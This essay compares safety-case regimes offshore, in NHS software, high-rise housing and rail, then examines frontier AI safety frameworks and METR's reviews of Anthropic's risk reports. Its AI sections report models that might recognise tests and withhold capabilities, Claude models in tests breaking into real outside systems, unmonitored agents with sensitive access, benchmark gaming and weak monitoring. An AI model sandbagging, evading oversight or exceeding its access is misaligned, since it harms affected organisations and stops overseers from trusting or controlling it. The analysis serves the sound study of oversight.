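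Blocked nozzles are also still a concern. In a recent alert, *High Value Learning*, the industry body Step Change in Safety asks companies whether anyone reviews trends in nozzle blockages and water flow over several years, and whether their checks match the ways steel deluge pipes deteriorate, such as internal corrosion and marine growth. The second question calls for an adequacy review, and its inclusion suggests that some companies have not carried one out.

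### Documents of a thousand pages

The safety cases grew while HSE was finding gaps on the platforms. Thompson and Taylor, of the consultancy ERM, describe cases of 800 to 1,000 pages. Between 1992 and 2015, the number of regulations in the safety case rules rose from 17 to 41, and the number of schedules, which list what a case must contain, rose from 8 to 14. Thompson and Taylor found no sign that, before new rules were added in 2015, anyone had reviewed whether the existing ones reduced major accidents.

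Much of the length of safety cases has been attributed to a requirement that the document be self-contained. Specialists at the regulator assess it topic by topic, and the regulator's website listed 19 templates and guides for them. An expert on pressure systems may want to know each relief valve's type, settings and sizing calculation, while an electrical engineer wants diagrams and load studies. Each request is reasonable, but the case has to satisfy all of them. Operators must also cover the rules on workplaces, so the case deals with room temperature, skylights and washbasins as well as explosions and fires.

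The description of the safety management system alone can run to well over 100 pages. Cullen had asked for the system's objectives, its standards and the means of checking them, which Thompson and Taylor think a company could state in a short summary. Some operators describe an idealised system that fits the regulator's assessment templates instead of the one their workers use. The templates therefore encourage policy-practice decoupling.

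Thompson and Taylor argue that safety cases originally challenged how companies designed and ran their platforms, but that people now see them as a compliance exercise. They call a tick-box approach "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous". Once the regulator has accepted the document, it often sits on a shelf, and most of the workforce never reads it. If Thompson and Taylor are right, the safety case has partly become an enabling device.

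Thompson and Taylor give this as a professional opinion, without a survey of cases or a comparison of accident rates. The length of a safety case is not by itself evidence of decoupling, because a platform is complicated and specialists need the detail somewhere. The more telling complaint is that the detail hides the few controls that matter most. Powell found that workers did not understand how their equipment related to the safety case, which supports this complaint.

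The two consultants would keep the regime. They say it is widely accepted that writing a safety case during design, and updating it through the life of the platform, reduces the risk of major accidents. They cite no evidence for this, and their firm works in the field, though their criticism of bloated documents partly conflicts with a consultant's interest in writing them. They propose building the case around safety-critical equipment, explaining how the operator identified it, what it must do, and how anyone checks that it still does it. Other material would move to linked documents. They reject a standard template because filling it in could become another box-ticking exercise. Wijen described the same conflict between easy checking and useful content.

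### Who tests the case?

Shortening the documents would not have repaired the deluge systems. Hopkins argues that safety case regimes have worked well only under expert, independent regulators of the kind described earlier, whose inspectors check on site that the controls work.

Hopkins recommends that inspectors start from a bowtie diagram. This puts the accident, such as a gas leak, in the middle, with its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and marks the controls that should interrupt each path. An inspector can then go to the platform and look for those controls. Hopkins argues that because this work requires expertise, governments must pay inspectors much more than they have traditionally earned. He contrasts this approach with that of the American offshore regulator, whose director said in 2012 that it would do "very few audits" itself, so that companies would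 stay engaged in managing their own safety.

Key Programme 3 supports Hopkins in one respect. Inspectors who tested equipment found problems that more than ten years of accepting safety case documents had not revealed. Companies' own audits, on which Cullen had relied, had not dealt with these problems either, and Powell found that many audits were designed only to check compliance with procedures. Allford's *The process safety audit* reports the same preference for compliance checks in other hazardous industries.

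A bowtie audit can have the same weakness, because an inspector who works through the diagram may miss any cause it leaves out. Thompson and Taylor say that acceptance lasts for the life of the installation, and that afterwards the regulator can comment only on material changes and on breaches of the operator's own case. That favours adherence reviews. The five-yearly review covers whether the case is still adequate, but the operator carries it out. HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* likewise describes the regulator's task as ensuring that installations comply with "their accepted safety cases". Inspectors can still find inadequate equipment, as they did between 2004 and 2007, but the arrangement does not require them to question the original argument on every visit.

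Hopkins also cites Fitzgerald and Breen, who both hold that the failures of safety case regimes are all failures of implementation and that the approach is effective when properly applied. Much of what Key Programme 3 found fits that view, since operators neglected maintenance. The unmeasurable standards fit it less well, unless "properly applied" means "applied so that it works", in which case no failure could count against the approach.

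It is also hard to say how much of the benefit of site testing comes from the safety case. An inspectorate that enforced detailed rules could also test fire pumps and deluge systems, if the rules covered them. A good safety case improves on this by stating what the system must achieve on that particular platform, such as how much water must reach the compressors and how soon. Where operators had written only a general standard, inspectors had to judge much of this themselves.

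## What happened when other industries required safety cases?

The effort that goes into checking safety cases varies widely between industries. Offshore inspectors found faults that years of reading safety cases had missed. In the English health service, no national body checks whether the required safety cases for software exist. Owners of high-rise blocks of flats must send their safety cases to a regulator that has refused most of the applications it has decided. In railway signalling, an independent assessor examines the safety case before the regulator approves it.

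### Six industries and little evidence

The six-industry review by Sujan and colleagues is the broadest comparison of safety case practice. Specialists wrote a quick literature review for each industry in early 2011, two other experts checked each one, and people from industry and healthcare discussed the results at a workshop. The six-industry review is good evidence of what experienced people thought at the time, but weaker evidence of whether safety cases prevented accidents.

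The industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed better than leaving it implicit, not because of evidence that safety cases worked. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases is more effective than regulation without them. Regulators certify civil aircraft without requiring a safety case, and accident rates are extremely low. So an industry can become very safe without them, although safety cases might still help one that lacks aviation's safeguards. An official evaluation of the rules for onshore chemical sites, which require a similar document, also found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents.

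Practice varied even where the rules were clear. Some car makers used the safety case to store whatever documents the project had produced, and in extreme cases wrote bulky files that did little more than formally comply with the standard. The nuclear industry has required safety cases for longer than any of the others, and its regulator publishes detailed principles for assessing them. Yet the regulator had found common shortcomings in all eight qualities it expects of a safety case, including completeness, balance and intelligibility, though this may partly reflect how closely it looked.

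Sujan and colleagues advised healthcare to use safety cases to expose risk more than to prove that it was acceptable. Hospitals had no shared idea of acceptable risk and nothing equivalent to ALARP, so a hospital trying to prove a ward safe enough would have had no threshold to meet. It could still describe where patients were in danger, such as when the day team hands over to the night team, and use that to decide what to improve. This would also reduce the bias Leveson described, because the people writing the safety case would not have to reach a favourable conclusion.

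A hospital would be describing its own weaknesses to organisations that can punish it. Sujan and colleagues therefore want regulators to promise that an honest account will not have repercussions for the hospital. A regulator could hardly keep that promise if the account revealed a serious breach of the law, so this use of safety cases may work better inside a hospital than as a legal requirement.

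### Hospital software without a checker

For software, the English health service chose the conventional kind of safety case. Two legally binding standards apply. DCB0129 requires the supplier to assess the risks in its product's design, and DCB0160 requires each organisation that uses the product to assess the risks of using it there. A supplier can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital needs its own because its wards, patients and other software differ. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, must carry out the assessments.

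To find out how many of these safety cases exist, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. The 204 replies covered 14,747 deployments, with a product counted once for each organisation that uses it. Among deployments for which organisations gave details, 17 per cent had both safety cases and 70 per cent had no documented case of either kind. At the median organisation, about a quarter of products had both.

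Some of the safety cases counted as missing may exist. One organisation said that suppliers should provide their safety cases by default but that it did not record them. Other errors probably make compliance look better than it is. Hospital trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 products, and one organisation counted only its five core record systems, so many products that needed a safety case were left out of the figures. At least two of the researchers work for businesses that sell clinical safety services and could gain from a finding of poor compliance, but the organisations supplied the numbers themselves and had reason to make themselves look good.

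The organisations seem to lack both the will and the capacity to comply. A follow-up study, summarised by BMJ Group in August 2026, found that the average organisation had the equivalent of about one full-time clinical safety officer. Even that is probably generous, since the officers usually also had other duties. The earlier survey had found an average of 83 products per organisation. Officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, according to Oskrochi and colleagues. Still, 13 organisations, including a trust with 50 products, said that all their products had both safety cases, so compliance is possible at a moderate scale.

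*Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a report by HSSIB, England's national patient safety investigator, describes how little checking there was up to April 2026. NHS England, which maintains the standards, received no information on whether hospitals complied and took no action if they didn't. Some of its staff thought the Care Quality Commission, the hospital inspectorate, was responsible for checking, but could not get a clear answer. Suppliers assessed their own compliance to get onto an official purchasing list, and hospitals had to decide whether to believe them, sometimes without the expertise to do so. This is close to the "logic of confidence and good faith" in Meyer and Rowan's theory.

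One of HSSIB's examples shows the harm that can follow when this analysis is missing. A hospital trust had adapted its adult prescribing software for use with children, without clearly understanding the hazards this created. A four-year-old girl then received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions over a weekend, and a scan showed a new bleed in her brain. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns* gives the intended dose as 1,520 units and the prescribed dose as 15,000. A DCB0160 assessment should examine a change from adult to paediatric use, and the investigators found gaps in how the trust governed such changes.

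Nobody knows how often this happens. HSSIB found 127 incident reports that blamed prescribing software, but most were too vague to show what had gone wrong. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with examples of faults that stayed hidden, such as one in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women over nine years before anyone discovered or acted on it. They chose their examples because something had gone wrong, so the examples do not show how dangerous the typical undocumented system is.

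The survey mainly shows policy-practice decoupling, and the missing documents are strong evidence of it. It provides much less evidence about the quality of the existing safety cases, which Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess. They do report that some organisations lightly edit a template or adopt another hospital's case without tailoring it to their own wards. A national testing programme described by HSSIB also found that hospitals using the same supplier's software differed markedly in how well it caught dangerous prescriptions. A hospital that had only its supplier's safety case would therefore know little about its own risk.

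A change in the law may bring penalties for suppliers and hospitals that ignore such standards. HSSIB could not establish how anyone would monitor compliance. Without monitoring, the penalties would apply mainly to organisations that had already harmed somebody.

### High-rise flats and the refused certificates

The Building Safety Act 2022 followed the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Under the Act, whoever is responsible for a high-rise residential building in England must assess the risks of fire and structural failure and prepare a safety case report. The Building Safety Regulator calls buildings in for assessment, starting with groups it considers riskier, such as the tallest blocks and those with combustible cladding. According to Chambers' *A year of transition for the Building Safety Regulator*, the responsible organisation must then apply for a building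 assessment certificate and submit its safety case report.

Most applications have failed. By 2 July 2025 the regulator had refused 125 of the 170 it had assessed, or 74 per cent, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*. By May 2026 it had refused 658 in 1,012 decisions, according to the regulator's figures obtained by Brocade, a company that publishes guidance for building managers.

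| Organisation responsible for the building | Applications decided | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-manage companies, run by leaseholders | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| Resident management companies | 96 | 78 | 81% |
| Local authorities | 182 | 146 | 80% |
| Registered providers of social housing | 139 | 69 | 50% |
| Public sector building control bodies | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| All applications, including other owners | 1,012 | 658 | 65% |

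Local authorities did almost as badly as companies run by residents, so the companies' lack of professional staff can't fully explain their poor results. Brocade suggests that the age and complexity of the buildings matter, along with the order in which the regulator called them in.

The refusal rate does not measure how many buildings were dangerous. When the regulator refuses an application, it may ask for a better plan for consulting residents or require major structural repairs, and it does not keep statistics on its reasons. Andrew Saunders, a policy adviser at the regulator, told Inside Housing that safety cases ranged from two and a half pages to 732, against an ideal of 30 to 40. A few did not mention structural failure. Some owners assumed the fire risk assessment they had already done for another law was enough. These owners had not done the analysis the Act requires, which is policy-practice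 decoupling, and the regulator found it by reading the reports.

Such close reading takes time. Between July 2025 and May 2026, the regulator decided about 80 applications a month. At that pace, it would have needed about 13 more years to decide applications for the rest of the 13,699 buildings on the register. By May 2026, it had not yet requested applications for 11,717 of the registered buildings.

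In July 2026 the regulator announced that it would change its approach. Mills & Reeve's *Building safety* (2026) reports that assessments were taking "twice as long as initially expected" and that the refusal rate for the year so far was 66 per cent. According to NFRC (2026), the roofing trade body, the regulator would call in new applications only where necessary until the revised system was ready. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Building safety update* (2026) says the regulator would also concentrate first on organisations with several buildings, give small resident-run blocks more time, and simplify its criteria.

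Simpler criteria could help owners concentrate on serious risks, but they will also make later results harder to interpret. If refusals fall in 2027, the buildings may have become safer, the reports may have improved, or the test may have become easier. The refusal rate had already fallen slightly before the change, to about 63 per cent of applications decided after July 2025. The regulator began with groups it considered riskier, so a different mix of buildings could explain that fall.

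### Are the buildings being repaired?

No published count links physical repairs to safety cases. The nearest figures concern a separate requirement that owners get the Building Safety Regulator's approval before starting major building work. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) records 92 decisions on remediation work in the twelve weeks to 29 March 2026, against 228 in the whole of 2025, with 61 per cent approved. By late June, the regulator was approving 85 per cent of these applications. Owners may replace cladding for reasons unrelated to a safety case, so these figures show that the regulator is approving repairs but not what prompted them.

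Many repairs are still outstanding. In *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, Loc (2026) reported in October that approvals took 33 weeks and that 4,697 blocks were being monitored for possible cladding work, 12 per cent more than in January. The increase may be partly due to officials finding more unsafe buildings.

The delays may mean that checking itself is getting in the way of safety. Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a House of Lords committee welcomed the extra scrutiny but called the delays "unacceptable" because residents were still living behind dangerous cladding. Inside Housing's *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval* describes regulatory staff learning on the job and quotes a complaint that owners needed approval to change a boiler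 system and drill a few holes.

This would be means-ends decoupling if residents lost more safety through waiting than they gained from better repairs. Nobody has measured either, and a badly planned repair can make a building more dangerous. The government seems to accept that the balance was wrong for some work. Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* describes a government consultation on letting owners begin a wider range of urgent safety work without prior approval. The regulator has also set up a unit to investigate owners whose repairs are not progressing, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Latest news and updates*. The unit checks progress on the building itself, which someone reviewing safety case reports can't see.

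### Railways and the cost of reopening an approved case

Britain introduced railway safety cases in 1994, when it privatised the network. Many companies now had to run trains safely on track that belonged to somebody else, so the company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train operators' cases. Serious train accidents per mile were already declining before privatisation and continued to decline through it, so the trend is weak evidence that safety cases worked. Sujan and colleagues think the cases probably helped, but accept that their effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

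In 2006 new regulations replaced the operators' safety cases with safety certificates, and required the managers of track and stations to hold a similar document called a safety authorisation. Britain made the change to implement a European directive that introduced common certification across member states. Operators still had to satisfy the regulator that their safety management systems were adequate. The change is therefore poor evidence that railway safety cases had failed.

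Engineers still write safety cases for signalling projects, which follow European standards. Under these standards, engineers should manage safety throughout a project and use the case to summarise the results. But Weits and Stanghellini, who have both managed safety on large signalling projects, write in *Misuse of safety cases* that in practice the contents and deadline of the case often determine which safety work people do and when they do it.

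Early in a project, optimistic managers accept draft documents and leave detailed checks for later. The customer cannot easily see how the contractor is managing safety, so it waits to judge this by the safety case. The contractor then rushes to complete test reports, design records and the hazard list before the deadline. If an assessor then asks for more evidence, the contractor is tempted to supply the minimum, it may be too late to change the design, and work that nobody asks for may never be done.

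The difficulties continue after approval. Changing the system invalidates the safety case unless engineers can show the change is insignificant or send the case through assessment again. That is slow and expensive, so they tend to leave the system alone. In one rail project, a minor error in calculating the distances at which trains approach a signal meant signallers could cancel a route manually only if they knew any approaching train had stopped. The project team decided not to update the approved application, so for a long time signallers had to remember a restriction that a corrected calculation would presumably have made unnecessary.

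The late work is mainly a gap between policy and practice, because under the standard, engineers should start preparing the case much earlier. The uncorrected calculation is closer to means-ends decoupling, because everyone followed an approval procedure meant to block unsafe changes, and it also blocked an improvement. But the same procedure may have stopped several bad changes that nobody remembers, so one example can't show that it made signalling less safe overall.

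Weits and Stanghellini do not count how often any of this happens. They drew their examples from experience but simplified them, and call their paper "to some extent" a work of fiction. It is useful as an expert account of how close checking can go wrong, but it is not a survey of the industry. They propose keeping the safety records up to date throughout the project and producing a short case from them whenever someone needs one. An assessor would then have to check the records, since a ten-page summary could hide a good deal.

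### Does closer checking change the kind of failure?

| Regime | Strength of scrutiny | Gap the evidence shows | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | Weak: no national body checks compliance | Policy-practice | Very sure that documents are missing, unsure how much harm follows |
| High-rise flats | Strong for buildings called in, but most are still waiting | Policy-practice, with possible means-ends decoupling in the approval of repairs | Sure of the refusals, unsure of the reasons and the effect on safety |
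| Railway signalling | Strong: an independent assessor, then the regulator | Some of both | Unsure, because the account rests on simplified examples |

Weak checking seems to go with non-implementation. The hospital figures are the clearest case, and the Nimrod safety case failed in a similar way when an independent adviser approved reports it had not read. The pattern under close checking is less clear. Close checking of high-rise buildings has so far mostly revealed that owners had not done the required analysis. Offshore, inspectors who tested equipment mainly found neglected maintenance, along with some performance standards too vague to be useful.

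Means-ends decoupling is also easier to see in closely checked industries, whether or not checking causes it. If a hospital has no safety case, nobody can find out whether following one would have protected patients. Engineers who have carried out every step on a signalling project have a chance to notice that a step is useless. The industries differ in money and experience too. Signalling firms have worked with safety cases for decades, while many resident management companies are writing their first.

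What regulators examine may matter as much as how closely they examine it. If a regulator judges only the document, the safety case can become an enabling device. If the NHS begins to enforce its software standards, researchers could test this by checking whether hospitals that write their missing safety cases also get better at stopping dangerous orders, such as a tenfold overdose. The NHS already has a programme that tests whether prescribing systems catch such orders.

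## Do the safety documents required of AI developers show either pattern?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are only beginning to write documents comparable to the safety cases of older industries. The main laws on frontier AI don't require a full safety case. Developers usually write a safety framework, a company policy on how to identify and control catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. A framework resembles a safety management system because it covers all of a company's models. The argument that a particular model is safe goes into a separate risk report, if the company writes one.

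### What the laws require

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main document | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework | No annual outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework | No annual outside audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Published safety framework | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
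| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | A framework for the EU's AI Office and a report on each model | The company assesses its own framework |

New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

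California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine makes following the framework a legal duty, but the developer decides how much to promise in it. The developer also doesn't need a regulator to accept the framework before releasing a model, whereas an offshore operator needs an accepted safety case to produce oil.

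The European code comes closer to a safety case. Companies that sign it must justify to the AI Office why each model's risks are acceptable. They must also assess whether they follow their framework and whether it is adequate, but they do this themselves.

### Two questions for an auditor

Suppose a framework commits a company to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons before release. An adherence review checks that the company ran the test on the right model and in time. An adequacy review examines whether a model that passed could still help somebody make a weapon, perhaps because the testers gave up too early, or because the model recognised the test and withheld answers it could have given.

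*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders could do an adherence review, which it calls a compliance review. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and the company's publications. The company then announces that a review took place, and does not delay any release to wait for the result. In the most thorough version, every twelve months accountants and technical experts also interview staff and examine internal reports, code and monitoring systems. They check a detailed list of controls, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

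The minimal version would probably miss a technician who signs for a pump test without starting the pump. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase adherence, partly because research on other kinds of audit found that employees perform better when they expect to be audited. They also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. They have some stake in the proposal, since one of them works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and is on their list of possible reviewers.

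Even the thorough version can only hold a company to what it has promised. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an unreachable standard can't be the only reason for the low scores.

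Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, and none scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave an auditor little to check. A company can keep a promise to consider a pause just by discussing one. Stelling and colleagues therefore have good reason to criticise audits that check only whether a company complied with its own policy. If the Illinois auditors check nothing more, companies with vague frameworks will pass most easily.

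These scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025. A company may do much more than its framework requires, or less. Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for having a commitment but did not judge its quality.

They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A company can close a gap between policy and practice by lowering its promise to match what staff already do. It then passes every adherence review without reducing the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a public dispute on this point. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also complained that the company had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with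 nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei has a point, because a safety test can become useless within months as models improve, and Wijen's theory predicts that rigid rules will fit such a field badly. But if the rules are flexible, somebody outside the company has to judge whether it used that flexibility well, which requires an adequacy review. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2025 found that few organisations check whether their documented controls match real outcomes. The controls may still work, but most organisations would be slow to find out if they didn't.

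### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let METR examine its reasoning several times, first for a 2025 report on the risk that Claude models might sabotage the company's work or that of its users. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's own policy.

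The main case so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section deals with misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims, evidence under each and a list of limitations. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Six months earlier it had rated it very low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

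According to Stelling and colleagues, a case that a frontier model is safe usually relies on some mixture of three arguments. The developer can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it is unlikely to try (alignment).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but their confidence came mainly from the models' limited capabilities and much less from safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led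 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the models for the review. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. After its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept their conclusions. The veto gives little reason to doubt a review this critical, though it would be a good reason to doubt a favourable one.

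In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on a different section of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that the risk of a model automating research was very low. Models had begun to score too high on the usual tests for the results to mean much, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The reviewers objected to the small sample and how the questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

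### Why low risk does not vindicate the report

A platform that has not yet started producing gas won't have a gas fire, whatever the state of its fire-water nozzles, so its safety record is no evidence that the fire-water system works. The safety record of an AI model too weak to do much damage is similarly poor evidence that its safeguards work.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the chance that a model is capable of causing one, multiplied by the chance that it would try, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards would fail. In an invented example, the last two chances are each 50 per cent with poor methods and fall to 5 and 10 per cent respectively with good methods.

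| | 1% chance that the model is capable | 90% chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Poor alignment and safeguards | 0.25% | 22.5% |
| Good alignment and safeguards | 0.005% | 0.45% |

The risk is low in both rows of the first column, so a developer with poor methods could truthfully report a low risk, and years without a catastrophe would seem to confirm that its methods worked. The quality of the methods makes a difference only once the model is capable, but the difference is then very large. The real risk from a capable model may be even higher than the table shows, because such a model is probably also better at evading safeguards.

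Means-ends decoupling can therefore occur even when the conclusion is true and the outcome is good. Anthropic carried out its assessments and wrote them up at length, but METR doubts that they would have revealed a more dangerous situation, much as the pump test never revealed the blocked nozzles.

The comparison has limits. The reviewers found that Anthropic had not shown its alignment and monitoring methods to be sufficient, which is weaker than finding that the methods do little. Some of the report's work was useful under any interpretation, since its first claim concerns what the models could do covertly, and the reviewers accepted the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The report also lists ways its argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Any gap here will do serious harm only if capabilities grow faster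 than the methods improve.

The August report also contains clear evidence of policy-practice gaps. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests, had a gap that it did not notice for eleven months. It then raised its earlier estimate of that risk. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including an instance of unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. An adherence review might have found either problem sooner. Outsiders know about these problems because Anthropic published them, so a company that publishes less will look better on this kind of evidence.

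### What changed under review

Some of the changes after METR's reviews were corrections to documents. Anthropic revised its 2025 report while METR was reviewing it. For a later report on the risk of sabotage, METR (2026) reviewed one version from February and another from March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text. METR also expected revisions after its May review. Counting a survey answer correctly makes a report more accurate but doesn't change the model, much like the corrective actions that Hutchinson and colleagues found after audits.

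In another case, preparing for outside scrutiny changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

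The faulty connection was an error more than a case of decoupling, since nobody seems to have knowingly left it in place. The first search was closer to means-ends decoupling, because Anthropic did the search and disclosed the results, but the method missed part of what the search was meant to find. The requirement to hand over the evidence exposed this without anyone having to criticise the search.

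A bigger change came on 15 October 2026, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. The new access addresses the main weakness of METR's misalignment review, its reliance on the company's own report. It was not a response to that review, which METR had begun under the old terms and published five days after the access began.

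METR published the first results of the new arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, so the two may have disagreed about whether the warning system had worked.

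*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also put its central estimate slightly below 2, but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold of 2 and how unsure it was.

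Better access for evaluators has not let the public see what the evaluators see. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had most informed them. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust, as they previously took Anthropic's.

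### Should AI developers write safety cases?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that if very powerful AI systems arrive within a few years, companies probably won't be able to show convincingly that the systems pose little risk. Greenblatt thinks the technical problem is too hard to solve in that time, and that competition makes a company unlikely to stop if it fails. Greenblatt therefore argues that people who want to reduce the risk should rely less on such safety cases and put more effort into measures that would help even if companies carry on without them.

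METR's review supports Greenblatt's first point. If a company can't rule out misalignment in a 186-page report on models of limited capability, it will have more trouble once it can no longer argue that its models are incapable of serious harm. Greenblatt's second point is a forecast about behaviour under pressure, and the evidence on it is mixed. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents, but slowing down for a while is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping until a safety case is complete.

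*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defends the method, arguing that AI researchers have adopted the form of the safety case without enough of the practice that other industries built up around it. It reworks an example about a model that has dangerous knowledge of weapons and only appears to share its developers' goals. The paper is a fair answer to people who reject safety cases because the early AI versions were poor, but a weaker one to Greenblatt, whose main worry is a shortage of time, evidence and willingness to stop. Better reasoning can identify a missing measurement but can't supply it. Even in established industries, there is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce risk.

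Cotra, who investigates AI companies for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the debate about verification has started too early. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. A model may also do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned to game the benchmark in training. This is a severe form of what Wijen calls opacity. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgement and companies can learn from one another. The redactions in November show that publishing will be difficult even when a company has invited the investigators in.

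Cotra's argument is a reason not to set detailed requirements yet. If a legislature orders every developer to run today's alignment tests, developers will run them and an auditor will be able to confirm it, but the tests may stop measuring anything useful. Waiting for settled methods is also a problem, since developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. A duty to publish evidence and admit outside investigators would partly avoid both problems, because it doesn't depend on any particular test being right.

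### How much the record can show

California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. So far the laws have mainly produced documents. Most of the detailed evidence about practice comes from one company, Anthropic, and one evaluator, METR. Anthropic volunteered for METR's reviews, which were not audits under any of these laws. A company that refuses such reviews could have worse gaps of either kind that nobody has seen.

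The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence with AI models than with an oil platform. An old platform changes little from year to year, but a developer replaces its models within months, so one model's safe record may be poor evidence that its successor is safe.

Smaller failures are more informative, as gas leaks are on offshore platforms. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because it had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. Researchers could measure an assessment's sensitivity directly by training a model to misbehave in a known way and giving it to assessors who don't know what to look for. In the August report, Anthropic already cites as evidence its experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models. If outside teams ran such tests at several companies, they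 could estimate how often an assessment finds the planted fault. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because planted faults may be easier to find than unintended ones. But an assessment that missed most of the planted faults would clearly be weak evidence that a model is safe.
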